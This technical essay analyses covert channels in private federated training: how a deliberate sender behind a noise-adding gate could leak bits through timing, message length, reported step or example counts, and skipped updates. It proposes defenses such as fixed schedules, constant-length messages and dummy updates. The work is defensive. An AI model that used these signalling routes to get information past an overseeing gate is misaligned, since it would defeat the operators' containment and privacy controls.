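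The method needs much longer delays when the sender is signaling deliberately, because the bound t has to cover the full range of times the sender could choose. For a one-hour window, t is an hour and the average delay is 15.5 hours. Even with that delay, a sender that signals by sending at either the start or the end of the window gets about 0.13 bits through per update.

A uniform delay of 0 to 31 hours has the same average but leaves only about 0.03 bits. The Laplace delay protects an individual better because, apart from the one-in-a-million failures, no arrival time is much more likely under one choice than the other. Under the uniform delay, about 3% of arrivals reveal the sender's choice completely. For a sender with thousands of updates, the average number of bits matters more, and the uniform delay is better by that measure.

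Random delay always leaves some chance that the privacy guarantee fails (δ > 0), because delay can only make a program run longer. In *Securing Unbounded Differential Privacy Against Timing Attacks*, Ratliff and Vadhan therefore look for guarantees with δ = 0. If the maximum amount of data is public, a program can achieve this simply by always taking as long as it would in the worst case.

Keeping the amount of data private reduces accuracy somewhat. A program given no data soon stops. With δ = 0, anything that can happen on one dataset must be possible on every other, so the program must sometimes stop just as soon on a huge dataset, before it can compute anything useful. The chance of such a useless answer can shrink as the data grows if the computer can draw large random numbers in one step and knows the size of its input. If the computer can only flip coins, that chance can't fall below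 a fixed level, although the designer can make the level very small.

A gate can avoid this trade-off by publishing the length of its window, but it still needs real hardware with predictable timing. Both papers count instructions on an idealized computer where every instruction takes the same time, so their proofs don't cover time measured in seconds.

### Why length depends on content

A model update doesn't need to vary in length. A list of 1.4 million numbers at 32 bits each takes 5.6 megabytes, whatever the numbers are. The variation comes from attempts to save space and from the fields around the list.

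Many systems send sparse updates, which leave out numbers that are zero or close to it and list the positions of the rest. If the sender decides how many of a million numbers to include, the length of the message can carry up to 20 bits. If the receiver can read the positions, the choice of 10,000 positions out of a million can carry about 80,000 bits. Noise on the values at those positions doesn't hide this information, so the gate has to either pick the positions itself, without looking at the update, or add noise to all million numbers.

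Compression also makes a message's length depend on its content. Like rounding, compression is harmless if the gate does it after adding noise, because the length then reveals nothing that the noised update doesn't already reveal.

The other fields have no such protection. Protocol buffers, a common format for structured messages, store small whole numbers in fewer bytes than large ones. A count of 127 examples takes one byte, and a count of 128 takes two. Encrypting the message hides the count but leaves the extra byte visible. Text fields, such as error messages, can vary much more in length.

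### Google's experiment with 27 bytes

*Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks* (Bell-Clark, Cheu and colleagues at Google, March 2026) shows how much a small difference in message length can reveal. It examines a platform that computes statistics from encrypted data uploaded by phones. The computation runs in confidential virtual machines, whose memory the host computer cannot read. Several of these machines each count part of the data and send their encrypted partial results to another, which combines them and adds noise. Only the final result is noisy, so the messages between the machines depend on the exact data.

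*Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) introduced the platform and left timing, message sizes and memory access patterns for future work. The 2026 study assumes a malicious insider who can watch the network and upload data from fake users.

In the example, the system counts how many people use each combination of app and phone type. The insider's fake users contribute only to the Android groups for Reddit, Instagram, X, TikTok and YouTube. The insider then lets in one real person, who uses Reddit. If that person has an Android phone, the group already exists, and the partial result is 190 bytes long. If the person has an iPhone, the machine adds a new group, and the result is 217 bytes long. The insider can therefore tell which type of phone the person has from the length of the result, without decrypting anything.

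The second attack uses changes in memory. The machine stores its counts in a table that grows whenever the number of distinct groups reaches certain fixed sizes. The insider fills the table almost to one of these sizes and then lets in the real person's data, which makes the table grow only if it adds a new group. Growth causes a burst of page faults, which occur when the machine tries to use memory that is not yet in place, and a standard Linux monitoring tool can count them from outside. In the demonstration, the table's keys were drawn from about 713,000 values, and adding the one new key needed to make the table grow produced a visible spike.

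The defense against the first attack is random padding. The software works out Δ, the largest number of bytes by which one person can change the message, and draws noise from a Laplace distribution with scale Δ/ε. Because padding can only make a message longer, it first adds a fixed amount,

τ = Δ + (Δ/ε) · ln(1/(2δ)),

and in the rare cases where the noise would still make the total negative, it adds no padding at all. If 27 bytes were the most one person could change, ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001 would require about 257 bytes of padding on average. The real bound depends on the longest text a person can submit, so the system has to limit that too.

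The padding would more than double a 190-byte message, but it doesn't grow with the number of groups. Bell-Clark and colleagues measured the overhead for 256 to 2,048 groups and found that it halved each time the number of groups doubled.

A proposed defense against the memory attack makes the table grow at a random point, always before it is full. After each new entry, the program compares a noisy count of the entries with a noisy threshold to decide whether to enlarge the table. Replacing one person's data can't raise the count at one moment and lower it at another, so each comparison needs only half as much noise as in the standard method.

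Google has added the padding to its open-source library. The researchers list the timing of messages between machines as an open research problem, along with three channels that need deeper access to the host computer: where a machine reads and writes data, where it fetches instructions, and when its stored data changes.

### Random padding and constant length

Google's random padding hides the effect of one person on a message built from many people's data. A sender that controls the whole message can vary its length by much more than the padding is designed to hide. Suppose the padding is set for differences of 27 bytes, but the sender can vary the length by up to 27,000 bytes. The sender can then choose among 101 lengths spaced 270 bytes apart, and the receiver will identify the right one more than 99% of the time, so each message can carry about 6.7 bits.

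The gate could set the padding for the full 27,000 bytes instead. With the same ε and δ, padding would then average about 257,000 bytes per message. A sender using only the shortest and longest messages could still convey about 0.13 bits per message, or roughly 640 bits over 5,000 messages. If the sender repeated a single yes-or-no answer 50 times, a receiver that averaged the lengths would get the answer wrong less than 1% of the time.

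If the gate pads every message to the longest permitted length, it adds at most 27,000 bytes. The sender then gets zero bits through message length however often it tries, because there is no variation to average. Against a deliberate sender, this is safer than random padding at ε = 1, which also adds almost ten times as many bytes. Random padding makes sense when the largest possible message is unknown or very large and the aim is to hide one person's small contribution to the message.

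Many systems compromise by rounding each length up to one of a few sizes, but the sender can still convey information by choosing among them. Rounding up to a power of two between a kilobyte and a gigabyte leaves 21 sizes, enough to carry 4.4 bits per message, which is about six times the payload's limit at z = 1.

Variable-length compression saves little space on noised updates, so the gate can do without it. If the gate rounds the noised numbers to a grid as coarse as the noise, as Kalinin and Pagh's method allows, nearly all of them fall within a few steps of zero. At z = 1, four bits per number are enough, since values beyond that range are so rare that the gate can cut them off without affecting training. An update of 1.4 million numbers then always takes 0.7 megabytes. Even ideal compression would only cut that by about half, because the noise is random.

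Every other field also needs a fixed width. If a value doesn't fit, the gate has to shorten it, because sending a second message would reveal that the first was full.

### What eavesdroppers have measured

Recent studies of network traffic show how well outsiders can read the timing and length of encrypted messages. *FLARE*, the 2025 Wi-Fi study, used a desktop computer as the server and a small Nvidia board, a Windows laptop and a MacBook as clients. The eavesdropper sat at the Wi-Fi access point and recorded the size, direction and timing of encrypted packets for about five minutes at a time, without taking part in the training or interfering with it.

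The goal was to identify the type of neural network each client was training. The study compared convolutional networks, used mainly for images, with recurrent networks, which process sequences. The convolutional networks sent data rarely and received it in large packets, while the recurrent ones exchanged smaller amounts more often. A classifier trained on these patterns scored over 98% on F1, a measure that accounts for both missed detections and false alarms, when all the traffic came from network types in its training data. When the traffic could also come from other types, it scored up to 91%.

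These results held across different hardware, datasets and ways of combining updates. Other conditions favored the eavesdropper. Each device trained only one model at a time and kept the same network address, so its traffic was easy to separate from everyone else's. All the clients also started each round together, so the study doesn't cover asynchronous training.

Hiding individual packets would not be enough to prevent this kind of leak, since the 5G attack in *FLINT* did without them.

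The scores in the Wi-Fi study don't measure a covert channel's capacity. The clients were not trying to signal anything, and the type of network stayed the same throughout training. Telling two equally likely types apart reveals one bit in total, however long the eavesdropper listens. A deliberate sender could change its timing and message length in every slot. Measuring how much it could convey would require an experiment in which the sender and receiver cooperate.

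Constant length doesn't completely hide the type of network, because larger models still send longer messages. But if the sender can't change the model, the length is the same in every slot, so the sender can't encode information in it.

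## Local steps and reported example counts

Even if every update has the same length and is sent at the same time, the message may still include a number showing how much training produced the update. Clipping, noise and norm padding don't change that number, and in most systems the sender supplies it.

### Why the counts vary and why servers want them

A participant usually trains for a set number of epochs (passes over its own data). With N examples, batches of B examples and E epochs, this takes E · ⌈N/B⌉ steps, where the brackets mean rounding up. *Surrogate Model Extension (SME)* (2023) notes that the training protocol generally fixes B, so the step count depends on how much data the participant has. With two epochs and batches of 32, a hospital with 3,200 records takes 200 steps and a clinic with 320 takes 20.

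The number of local steps also depends on hardware, since faster machines complete more steps in a round of fixed length (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2020, *Tackling the Objective Inconsistency Problem in Heterogeneous Federated Optimization*). Background programs, outages and memory limits can change one machine's count from round to round.

Servers ask for the example count because federated averaging uses it as a weight. If participant k has n_k examples, its weight is p_k = n_k / Σ n_j, and the server computes

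W ← W + Σ p_k Δ_k.

Common software weights model updates by example or step counts by default. TensorFlow's *build weighted fed avg* uses the number of examples, and Flower's *Source code for flwr.serverapp.strategy.fedavg* reads the weight from a field called "num-examples". NVFlare, NVIDIA's toolkit, uses the number of steps each participant reports for the round.

The step count may also be useful to the server, because ignoring it can move the model toward the wrong value. Suppose two senders have equal amounts of data and the model is a single number, x. Sender A's data fit best at x = 0 and sender B's at x = 10, so the right compromise is 5. Each step moves x by a thousandth of the remaining distance to the sender's own optimum. A has a slow computer and takes 10 steps per round, while B takes 30. At x = 5, A's update is about −0.05 and B's is about +0.15, so the average moves the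 model toward B. The model settles at 7.5, where B's steps are a third as long as A's and the two updates cancel.

Wang and colleagues' method, FedNova, divides each update by its number of steps, τ_k, before averaging:

W ← W + (Σ p_j τ_j) · Σ p_k Δ_k / τ_k.

The factor in front restores the overall size of the move. At x = 5, the two senders' average steps are −0.005 and +0.005. These cancel, so the model stays at the right compromise. In a 2020 test on CIFAR-10 with 16 participants taking between 16 and 408 steps, FedNova raised accuracy from 60.7% to 66.3%. Ignoring the step counts does not cause this harm if all participants have similar data.

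Unequal data make the distortion worse. *FedShuffle* (Horvath, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2022) shows that under federated averaging, a participant with three times as much data can have nine times the influence, because it takes three times as many steps and has three times the weight.

An isolated system with one sender needs neither count, because the sender's weight is always 1 and the multiplication by τ in FedNova's formula cancels the division by τ.

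### Where the choice shows

If the sender can choose any number of local steps from 1 to 64 and the message includes that number, the choice carries log₂ 64 = 6 bits per update, about eight times the payload's limit at z = 1. Sending a 128-bit key takes 22 updates, and 5,000 updates carry 30,000 bits. Example counts usually have a wider range, so they can carry more bits per update.

Receivers who never see the count field can also learn the count by comparing successive versions of the model, because weights scale the noise, as they do for stale updates. Suppose a gate adds the same amount of noise to two senders' updates, and the server weights them by example count. With counts of 3,000 and 1,000, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25, and the noise in the average has a standard deviation of 0.79 zC. If the first sender reports 1,000 instead, this falls to 0.71 zC. A receiver that knows the second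 sender's count can work out the first sender's count from the difference in noise.

A receiver can infer the number of steps from the computing time, even if nobody reports it. At 10 seconds per step, 64 possible counts give finishing times from 10 seconds to 10 minutes 40 seconds. If the sender transmits each update as soon as it is ready, a receiver that reads arrival times to the second can tell all 64 apart, which again gives 6 bits. If the sender is honest, the field and the timing give the same number, so together they still carry only 6 bits. A dishonest sender can report 12 steps and take as long as 50 would, so a designer has to add the two capacities.

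The update's norm also depends on the number of steps. One step of plain gradient descent moves the model by the learning rate η times the norm of the gradient, so after τ steps

‖Δ‖ ≤ η · τ · G,

where G is the largest gradient norm along the way. With η = 0.01 and G = 2, a single step gives a norm of at most 0.02, and 64 steps give at most 1.28. The actual norm is often smaller, because steps in different directions partly cancel. With momentum, which carries part of each correction over into the next, the limit is higher. At the common setting of 0.9, ten steps can move the model as far as 41 plain ones.

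Clipping and noise limit how much an update's norm reveals about the number of local steps, and norm padding removes that signal entirely. Extra steps also change the update's direction, but the noise hides this too. None of these defenses affects the reported example count or the computing time, so both can still carry information.

### Checking a reported count

The server never sees the clients' training examples, so it can't count them itself. *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2021) describes false counts as very easy to submit for this reason, and shows that they can damage a model even when the server uses defenses against malicious updates.

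In *Local Data Quantity-Aware Weighted Averaging for Federated Learning with Dishonest Clients*, Wu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tried to detect false example counts. In their experiments, 10 of 100 participants trained in each round, and one participant always tripled its reported example count. This lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points across four training methods. Their defense, FedDua, estimates the number of steps by dividing the size of the update by the learning rate and the average gradient, then applies a correction factor. With FedDua, accuracy was nearly the same as when everyone reported honestly.

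However, the participant supplies the average gradient and the correction factor. A sender willing to falsify its count could presumably falsify those too, but the experiments don't test this. A covert sender can also make a much smaller change than tripling its count. If its true count is 3,000 and the server accepts any report within 1% of that, the sender can choose among 61 values, which carry 5.9 bits and barely affect the model.

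A server can also try to infer the example count without the participant's help. In *Whispers of Data*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2025) train simulated participants on similar data and adjust the size of the simulated datasets until the gradient norms match the target's. They use the size estimates as a first step toward inferring which labels the target's data contain, but don't report how accurate the estimates were. Norm padding would remove the gradient norm information that this method uses.

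The counts can also help someone attack an honest sender. Dimitrov, Balunović and colleagues (2022), in *Data Leakage in Federated Averaging*, reconstruct training images by dividing the update by the learning rate and the number of steps, then searching for images that would produce the same result. Given the step count, the example count and the labels, they recovered 63% of the images of handwritten characters from updates sent without noise by an untrained network. They still recovered 51% to 56% when they guessed the number of epochs wrong. In a related test, adding enough noise to lower the model's accuracy by 4 points reduced the share recovered from 65.5% to 17.2%.

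Even a perfect check of the reported count would leave the channel open, because a sender can encode a message in a true count. One that wants to report 3,017 examples can train on exactly 3,017. *Secure Weighted Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2020) describes a protocol in which the server and each participant jointly compute the weight from encrypted data, but the channel stays open because the sender still chooses the data.

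### Taking the choice away

The simplest defense is for the gate to set the step count in advance and write the same number on every message, whatever the sender does. The field then carries zero bits. The gate doesn't have to check that the sender really took that many steps, since a sender that trains less makes the model worse but still can't use the field to send information to the receiver.

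Measuring the count is less effective. A gate that hands out the training batches can count them, so the sender can't report one number and take the time needed for another. But if the sender decides when to stop, its choice among 64 counts still carries 6 bits.

When there are many senders, the server may need a way to weight their updates. Some private systems weight them all equally. *Local Differential Privacy for Federated Learning with Fixed Memory Usage* (2025) has each participant add its own noise and the server take a plain average. Mehmood and colleagues likewise describe DP-FedAvg as adding noise to an unweighted sum. Equal weighting changes what training aims for, however. Suppose A has 1,000 examples and a best value of 0, while B has 3,000 examples and a best value of 10. The best compromise is 7.5 if the server weights by data and 5 if it weights equally.

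Capped weights are a compromise between equal weights and weights proportional to example counts. *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models* gives each participant a weight of min(n_k/ŵ, 1), where n_k is the participant's example count and ŵ is the cap, so all counts above the cap get the same weight. Counts below the cap still produce different weights, and an operator who receives the raw counts can read them all. A gate can prevent this by multiplying the clipped update by its capped weight before adding noise, then discarding the count. The weight is never more than 1, so the update's norm stays within C and the limit on the payload still holds.

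The same paper considers having the server divide the sum by either the total weight expected in a round, which is fixed, or the actual total, with a minimum to keep it from getting too small. Dividing by the actual total requires at least twice as much noise for the same privacy, and that total also depends on the counts.

Dividing by the actual total of the selected participants' example counts can distort the average even if everyone is honest. In an example from Horvath and colleagues, three participants have 1, 2 and 3 examples, and the server picks two at random each round. The largest participant should have 50% of the influence but gets 45%, while the smallest gets 19% instead of 17%. Dividing each weight by the participant's chance of selection corrects the distortion.

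If nobody knows the expected total, the gate can release a noised sum of the counts. If it caps each count at M and adds noise with standard deviation M to the sum, one sender can convey at most 0.16 bits per release through its count. With 1,000 participants averaging half the cap, the total is 500M, and the noise's standard deviation is 0.2% of that. With one participant, the standard deviation would be at least as large as the count, but a single sender's update doesn't need a weight.

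In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2026) have the server learn the aggregation weights along with the model. If the server learns these weights only from noised updates and public data, they reveal nothing more about the sender than the noised updates do.

### What a fixed step count costs

In 2022, Horvath and colleagues compared two fixed-step rules with other methods. Under the minimum rule, everyone takes as many steps as the selected participant with the least data. The mean rule uses the average step count instead, so the total amount of training stays the same. Their own method, FedShuffle, lets participants take different numbers of steps but divides each one's learning rate by its number of examples. It also corrects the weights for the chance of selection.

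The researchers trained for 1,000 rounds with 16 participants in each. Participants had different amounts of the Shakespeare text data. They had equal amounts of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, but the researchers varied the number of epochs at random. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Method | Shakespeare | Shakespeare, with momentum | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, with momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
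| Minimum rule | 35.8 | 51.1 | 48.5 | 63.6 |
| Mean rule | 37.0 | 55.4 | 49.2 | 64.8 |
| Federated averaging | 48.6 | 64.6 | 50.3 | 63.0 |
| FedNova | 43.3 | 61.7 | 50.6 | 62.8 |
| FedShuffle | 59.6 | 67.6 | 51.1 | 64.5 |

On Shakespeare, the fixed-step rules scored 9 to 14 points below ordinary federated averaging. On CIFAR-100, they scored at most 2 points lower, and with momentum they scored slightly higher. A fixed count therefore seems to hurt performance little when participants have similar amounts of data and much more when they don't. The minimum rule leaves much of the larger participants' data unused, but that can't fully explain the lower scores, since the mean rule did nearly as badly with as many total steps as the other methods.

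These results are a weak guide to fine-tuning today's language models. The newer methods from Wu et al. and Parsa et al. change how the server weights updates, not how many steps participants take.

A gate shouldn't use either rule unchanged, because both calculate the step count from the participants' data. Under the minimum rule, a sender that claimed to have very little data could lower the count for everyone in the round, and all the other participants would see the lower count. The gate should set the step count before training starts.

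FedShuffle's scaling also limits the norm of an honest participant's update, however much data the participant has. With a batch size of one, a participant with n examples takes E · n steps at a learning rate of η/n, so the norm is at most η · E · G. A deliberate sender can ignore the scaling, and the server still uses example counts as weights, so the scaling doesn't replace the gate's defenses.

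A fixed step count may do the most harm to people whose data is held on slow devices. Suppose every device must complete 50 steps within five minutes. A device that takes one second per step finishes in 50 seconds, but one that takes 10 seconds per step needs more than eight minutes and misses every round. If the slow devices belong to poorer hospitals, the model isn't trained on data from those hospitals' patients and may serve them worse.

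Waiting for the slow machines would include their data but leave the fast ones idle for most of each round. Wang and colleagues warn that this can greatly lengthen training. Lowering the count to 30 would let both machines finish on time, but participants with more data than 30 steps can cover would not get through all of it. An isolated system with one sender has no such conflict, so its operator can choose any count that its hardware reliably completes.

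## Fixed schedules and dummy updates

Even reliable hardware sometimes misses a deadline, so a sender can deliberately delay or withhold an update and blame the hardware. If the gate forwards updates whenever they arrive, the receiver learns something from every delay and absence. A fixed schedule removes both signals. The gate releases one message in each slot, at a time the operator chose before training began, and releases a dummy update if the sender has supplied nothing by then.

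### The gate's routine

Before the run, the operator sets the clipping bound C, the noise multiplier z, the message length and the timetable. In each slot, the gate then does the following:

1. At a set reading time, it copies whatever the sender has left in a buffer that holds one update, and empties the buffer.
2. It substitutes the zero vector if the buffer was empty, if the sender was still writing, or if the contents have the wrong length or include a value that isn't an ordinary number.
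3. It clips the vector to C, or normalizes it to exactly C.
4. It adds fresh noise with standard deviation zC to every number.
5. It rounds the result to a fixed grid and packs it into a message of constant length, with the slot number and no other field that varies.
6. It holds the message until the release time and sends it.

An update that arrives after the reading time stays in the buffer for the next slot, unless the sender overwrites it with a newer one. The interval between reading and release has to be at least as long as the slowest possible run of the steps in between, so that the gate never releases an update late. The gate may notify the sender of a missed slot, since the receiver doesn't see that message.

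### Why a dummy adds no bits

The payload limit of 0.72/z² bits per update covers every way of choosing a vector with a norm of at most C, including choosing the zero vector. A sender that skips a slot in effect submits the zero vector, and the receiver gets only noise, so skipping does not change the limit for that slot.

At z = 1, visible absences would roughly double the channel's capacity. The sender could then either stay silent in each slot or send a payload of 0.72 bits. A silent slot carries no payload, so the two capacities don't add, and the combined capacity is log₂(1 + 2^0.72), or about 1.4 bits per slot. Over 5,000 slots, that is about 7,000 bits, compared with 3,600 when the gate fills silent slots with dummy updates.

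A receiver can sometimes detect a skipped update even when a dummy replaces it. Suppose the receiver knows which full-size update the sender would have sent, and the sender is equally likely to send it or skip. The receiver mistakes one for the other 31% of the time at z = 1, but almost never at z = 0.1. Skips don't raise the limit of 72 bits per update at z = 0.1, because a skip is one of the many messages the limit already covers. If 72 bits per update is too many, the remedy is to add more noise.

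Noised dummy updates come from research on ordinary privacy. *Privacy Amplification via Random Check-Ins* (Balle, Kairouz and colleagues, 2020) describes a protocol in which each phone picks a random time step and offers to take part in it. At each step, the server chooses one of the phones that turned up and uses its noised gradient. If none turned up, the server applies the same noise procedure to the zero vector and uses the result.

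A second version of the protocol leaves those steps empty and, at every other step, averages the gradients from everyone who turned up, so an adversary learns which steps were empty. Partly for this reason, the proven guarantee weakens by a factor that grows like e^(1.5ε₀), where ε₀ is the guarantee for a single noised gradient, and it no longer covers collusion among participants.

*Network Shuffling* (Liew, Kato and colleagues, 2022) also uses dummies, but without a central server to fill the gaps. Users pass noised reports to one another at random to hide where each came from, and a user with nothing to send submits a noised zero. Both papers assume that participants follow the protocol. The payload limit holds without that assumption if the gate makes the dummies itself.

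### What breaks it

Anyone can recognize a dummy without noise because it is a list of zeros, so the sender can again send a full bit per slot. Noise of slightly the wrong strength is nearly as bad. With a million coordinates, the receiver can measure the noise level of a single message to within about 0.07%, so it could almost always pick out dummies whose noise was half a percent too weak. The safest design sends real updates and dummies through the same code.

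Exact normalization divides a vector by its norm, so it fails on the zero vector, whose norm is zero. A computer returns "not a number" for every coordinate, and adding noise doesn't change this. The gate therefore has to replace the zero vector with a vector of norm C in a random direction, which is still within the payload limit.

Each dummy update should have a new random direction. If they all had the same direction, 1,000 dummies of length C would move the model 1,000C along one line. With random directions, they typically add up to about 32C, which is spread over all the weights and hidden by the noise.

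Clipping has a similar flaw if the sender submits an infinite value. The clipping factor becomes C divided by infinity, which is zero, and zero times infinity is again "not a number". The gate therefore checks for such values first.

If the gate crashes and processes a slot again with fresh noise, the receiver gets a second copy to average with the first. Reusing the same noise is also unsafe, as Eichner and colleagues explain. An operator who can repeat an analysis with the same noise could run it with and without a person's data, then subtract the results to cancel the noise. In a gate, the receiver could do the same if the sender changed its update between the crash and the retry.

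After a crash, Google's newer system never restarts from a state saved before its last release. In an example from Daly and colleagues, a program that releases a model every 10 rounds and crashes in round 206 may resume only from the states saved after rounds 200 to 205. A gate can more simply store the finished message before the release time and, after a crash, send either exactly that message or nothing.

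The receiver can still see that a crash delayed or removed a message. If the sender can cause crashes, for example by submitting something that exhausts the gate's memory, it can again signal through the presence or absence of messages. A fixed-size buffer that holds only numbers gives the sender few ways to attack the gate. *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* recommends keeping the privacy-critical components few so that reviewers can check them thoroughly, and this applies to the gate too.

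Error messages defeat the purpose of dummy updates. A status field with the four values "received", "missing", "late" and "malformed" can carry 2 bits per slot, nearly three times the payload's limit at z = 1, and free text can carry far more.

The sender must not be able to influence the schedule. If the gate ended a run of up to 5,000 slots when the sender reported that the model had stopped improving, the sender's choice of stopping point could carry 12.3 bits. A sender that shares a machine with the gate might also slow the gate down. If the sender could delay each release by up to 10 milliseconds, and the receiver read the times to the millisecond, the delays could carry up to 3.5 bits per slot. The gate should therefore have its own hardware.

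It also needs its own clock. Trusted execution environments have no trusted source of time, and Eichner and colleagues note that an honest time server doesn't solve this, because whoever controls the network can delay its replies. Their system therefore limits how many times a program may use the data, as well as for how long.

### Padding to a prediction

Dummy updates suit model training because losing one update does little harm. A database can't send noise in place of an answer, because its user needs the answer. It could delay every answer to match the slowest possible query, but that is often impractical.

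Askarov, Zhang and Myers (2010) proposed a compromise, now called predictive mitigation, in *Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels*. A mitigator sits between the program and the outside world and predicts when each result will be ready. It holds early results until the predicted time. If a result isn't ready by then, the mitigator switches to a longer prediction, usually double the old one. As long as results are ready on time, the receiver sees only release times it could have worked out beforehand. Each miss leaks a little information, because the receiver learns that the result took longer than predicted.

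Suppose the first prediction is 10 minutes, no update takes more than 10 hours, and the prediction never shrinks. After six doublings it is 640 minutes, and no further miss is possible. The sender can choose only when each doubling happens. Over 5,000 updates, that gives about 2 × 10¹⁹ patterns, or 64 bits for the whole run.

Holding every update for 640 minutes would leak nothing through timing, but the run would take six years instead of five weeks. A sender that used up its six misses early would slow a run under predictive mitigation to the same pace. With a fixed 10-minute schedule and dummy updates, the run would take five weeks and timing would add no bits to the payload limit, but an update that needs 10 hours would leave 59 or 60 slots to fill with dummies.

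The 64-bit bound depends on the prediction never resetting. If the gate went back to 10 minutes after each update, the sender could choose among seven release times and convey 2.8 bits per update.

*Predictive mitigation of timing channels in interactive systems* (Zhang, Askarov and Myers, 2011) extended the method to services that answer requests from many clients. Zhang and colleagues observed that a prediction can use any public information. A gate's predictions could use the model's size and the scheduled number of local steps, which would make misses rarer without revealing anything new.

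A limit on the total leak doesn't guarantee equal protection for every secret. In *Tail Victims in Termination Timing Channel Defenses beyond Cryptographic Kernels*, Wei, Harris and colleagues tested predictive mitigation on a web browser, a database and programs that analyze large graphs. In the browser test, the attacker used the time the browser took to guess which of 200 popular websites someone was visiting. The attacker could name three candidates, so random guessing would succeed 1.5% of the time.

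Predictive mitigation reduced the attacker's average success rate to 10.7%, but the attacker still identified close to 9% of the sites more than 90% of the time. Across all the programs, 2.51% of the secrets could be identified this reliably. The leak was worst for inputs whose running time was close to the point where the prediction doubles, and some inputs were easier to identify with the defense than without it. For example, runs of 9.9 and 10.1 minutes are hard to tell apart on a busy machine, but a mitigator with a 10-minute prediction pads them to 10 and 20 minutes.

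Wei and colleagues also tested random delay, with similarly uneven results. One setting cut the attacker's average success from 56.5% to 17% on a graph program but left it at 41.5% in the browser.

None of these programs was written to leak information, so an input fell near a doubling point only by chance. A deliberate sender can aim for one, but the number of possible patterns still limits how much it can send.

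### Google's two-stage training system

In Google's newer keyboard system, participants no longer have any control over the schedule. In the first stage, a phone fetches an encryption key from a service that runs in trusted hardware. Before using the key, the phone checks that a public log lists the service's software and an access policy, which contains the exact training program that may later read the data. The phone then encrypts its training data, ties it to that policy and uploads it. The key service releases the decryption key only to a program that matches the policy.

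In the second stage, after enough uploads have arrived, the program starts on trusted machines in the data center. It selects the uploads for each round, trains the model, and releases noised versions of the model during training.

Daly and colleagues compared the two systems on a Japanese language model, with 3,000 rounds of 6,500 contributions each. The older system used data from only 8.5 million phones over 38 days, and favored phones that were available often or at unpopular times. The new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used them all. Most of the available phones that didn't upload had no suitable data. Interruptions rarely stopped an upload, because uploading is much less work than a training round.

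The program can also space out each phone's contributions as widely as possible. For an English model, it had 11.8 million uploads. Using 6,500 per round, it can run for about 1,820 rounds before reusing any, so no phone contributes more than three times in 5,000 rounds. The table compares the two systems at 5,000 rounds. The older system's ρ is derived from its noise multiplier.

| English model after 5,000 rounds | Older system | Two-stage system |
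|---|---|---|
| Most contributions per phone | 8 | 3 |
| Smallest gap between contributions (rounds) | 561 | 1,822 |
| Noise multiplier used | 7.38 | 5.16 |
| Resulting ρ | about 0.39 | 0.232 |
| Noise multiplier needed for ρ = 0.232 | 9.54 | 5.16 |

The new system needs 46% less noise for the same privacy guarantee. Daly and colleagues tested new English models on real users, with 3.5 million phones in each group. The best model matched the production model on typing speed and on how often people changed the keyboard's suggestions. Its ρ was 0.215, compared with 0.641 for the production model, and training took three weeks instead of two months.

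The system achieves strong privacy and accuracy together, and may be able to do better, since the researchers tried only one configuration per model. The largest model tested so far had 10 million parameters. An isolated system with one sender probably can't reduce noise by as much.

The operator can still see whether a phone uploads and when. If the collection period lasts six days and the operator reads upload times to the second, a phone has about 518,000 moments to choose from, so its choice could carry up to 19 bits. That is well below the 65 bits that a phone's attendance pattern could carry in the older system's English model, but far more than the 0.33 bits that ρ = 0.232 allows the phone's data to convey through the trained model. The operator can also see the upload's length, unless the phone pads every upload to the same size.

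The operator also sees which uploads each round uses. A phone can't use this to signal, because the program chooses the uploads. Daly and colleagues suggest hiding the choice to strengthen the privacy guarantee, either by shuffling the uploads in a verifiable way or by having the program fetch more than it needs. If it fetched 65,000 uploads and used 6,500, the operator would know only that each had a one-in-ten chance of being in the round.

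Google built these protections to shield phone owners from the company's own operators and analysts. The threat model in Eichner and colleagues' original design includes analysts who write intrusive queries, operators who rerun programs, and fake users planted to expose a real one, but not a phone programmed to leak its own data.

The protection is incomplete even against an outside observer. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025) describes an earlier deployment built on the same components and states in a footnote that this deployment doesn't yet protect against leakage through side channels. Google later padded messages inside its data centers, but that doesn't affect what a phone can convey by choosing when to upload.

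### What a fixed schedule costs

An update that is ready at a random moment waits half a slot on average, or 30 minutes on an hourly schedule. Shorter slots reduce the wait, but the payload limit applies to each slot, so more slots a day can leak more bits. At z = 1, hourly releases let through up to 17 bits a day and half-hourly releases up to 35. An operator worried about leaks should therefore choose the longest slots that training can tolerate.

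Fixed deadlines also limit how much data the sender can process. *A Framework for Differential Privacy Against Timing Attacks* notes that a program with a constant running time has to either cut off its input or reveal an upper limit on the input's size. It calls constant time overkill for differential privacy, which only has to hide the effect of one person's data. That objection is fair for a public database, but a gate has to hide everything the sender might do.

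Every dummy update uses up a slot, and the gate must count it against the privacy budget like a real update. Otherwise, the run would last longer when the sender skipped more slots, and the receiver could infer the number of skips from the extra length.

Dummies also slow the model's training. As a rough model, suppose that real updates all push in a useful direction and that a fraction q of the slots hold dummies. The useful part grows in proportion to the number of real updates, while the noise grows with the square root of the number of slots. Matching the signal-to-noise ratio of a run without dummies then takes 1/(1 − q)² times as many slots. With 10% dummies, the run needs 23% more slots, which also raises the total payload limit by 23%. The server can't discard the dummies to save time, because if it could recognize them, it could also read the sender's signal.

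Dummies are much more common in Balle and colleagues' protocol. If 10,000 phones each have a 10% chance of joining one of 1,000 steps, about 368 steps will be empty. Raising the chance to 30% would reduce this to about 50 but roughly triple ε. They estimate that for linear problems, their method adds e (about 2.7) times as much noise as methods without dummies need for the same level of privacy. A single sender on dependable hardware should miss far fewer slots, and skipping many on purpose would make its own model worse.

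The extra traffic is negligible for one sender, since 5,000 messages of 0.7 megabytes come to 3.5 gigabytes. But it is a serious problem for a fleet of phones, because if 1% of the phones take part in each round and the rest have to send dummies, traffic rises a hundredfold.

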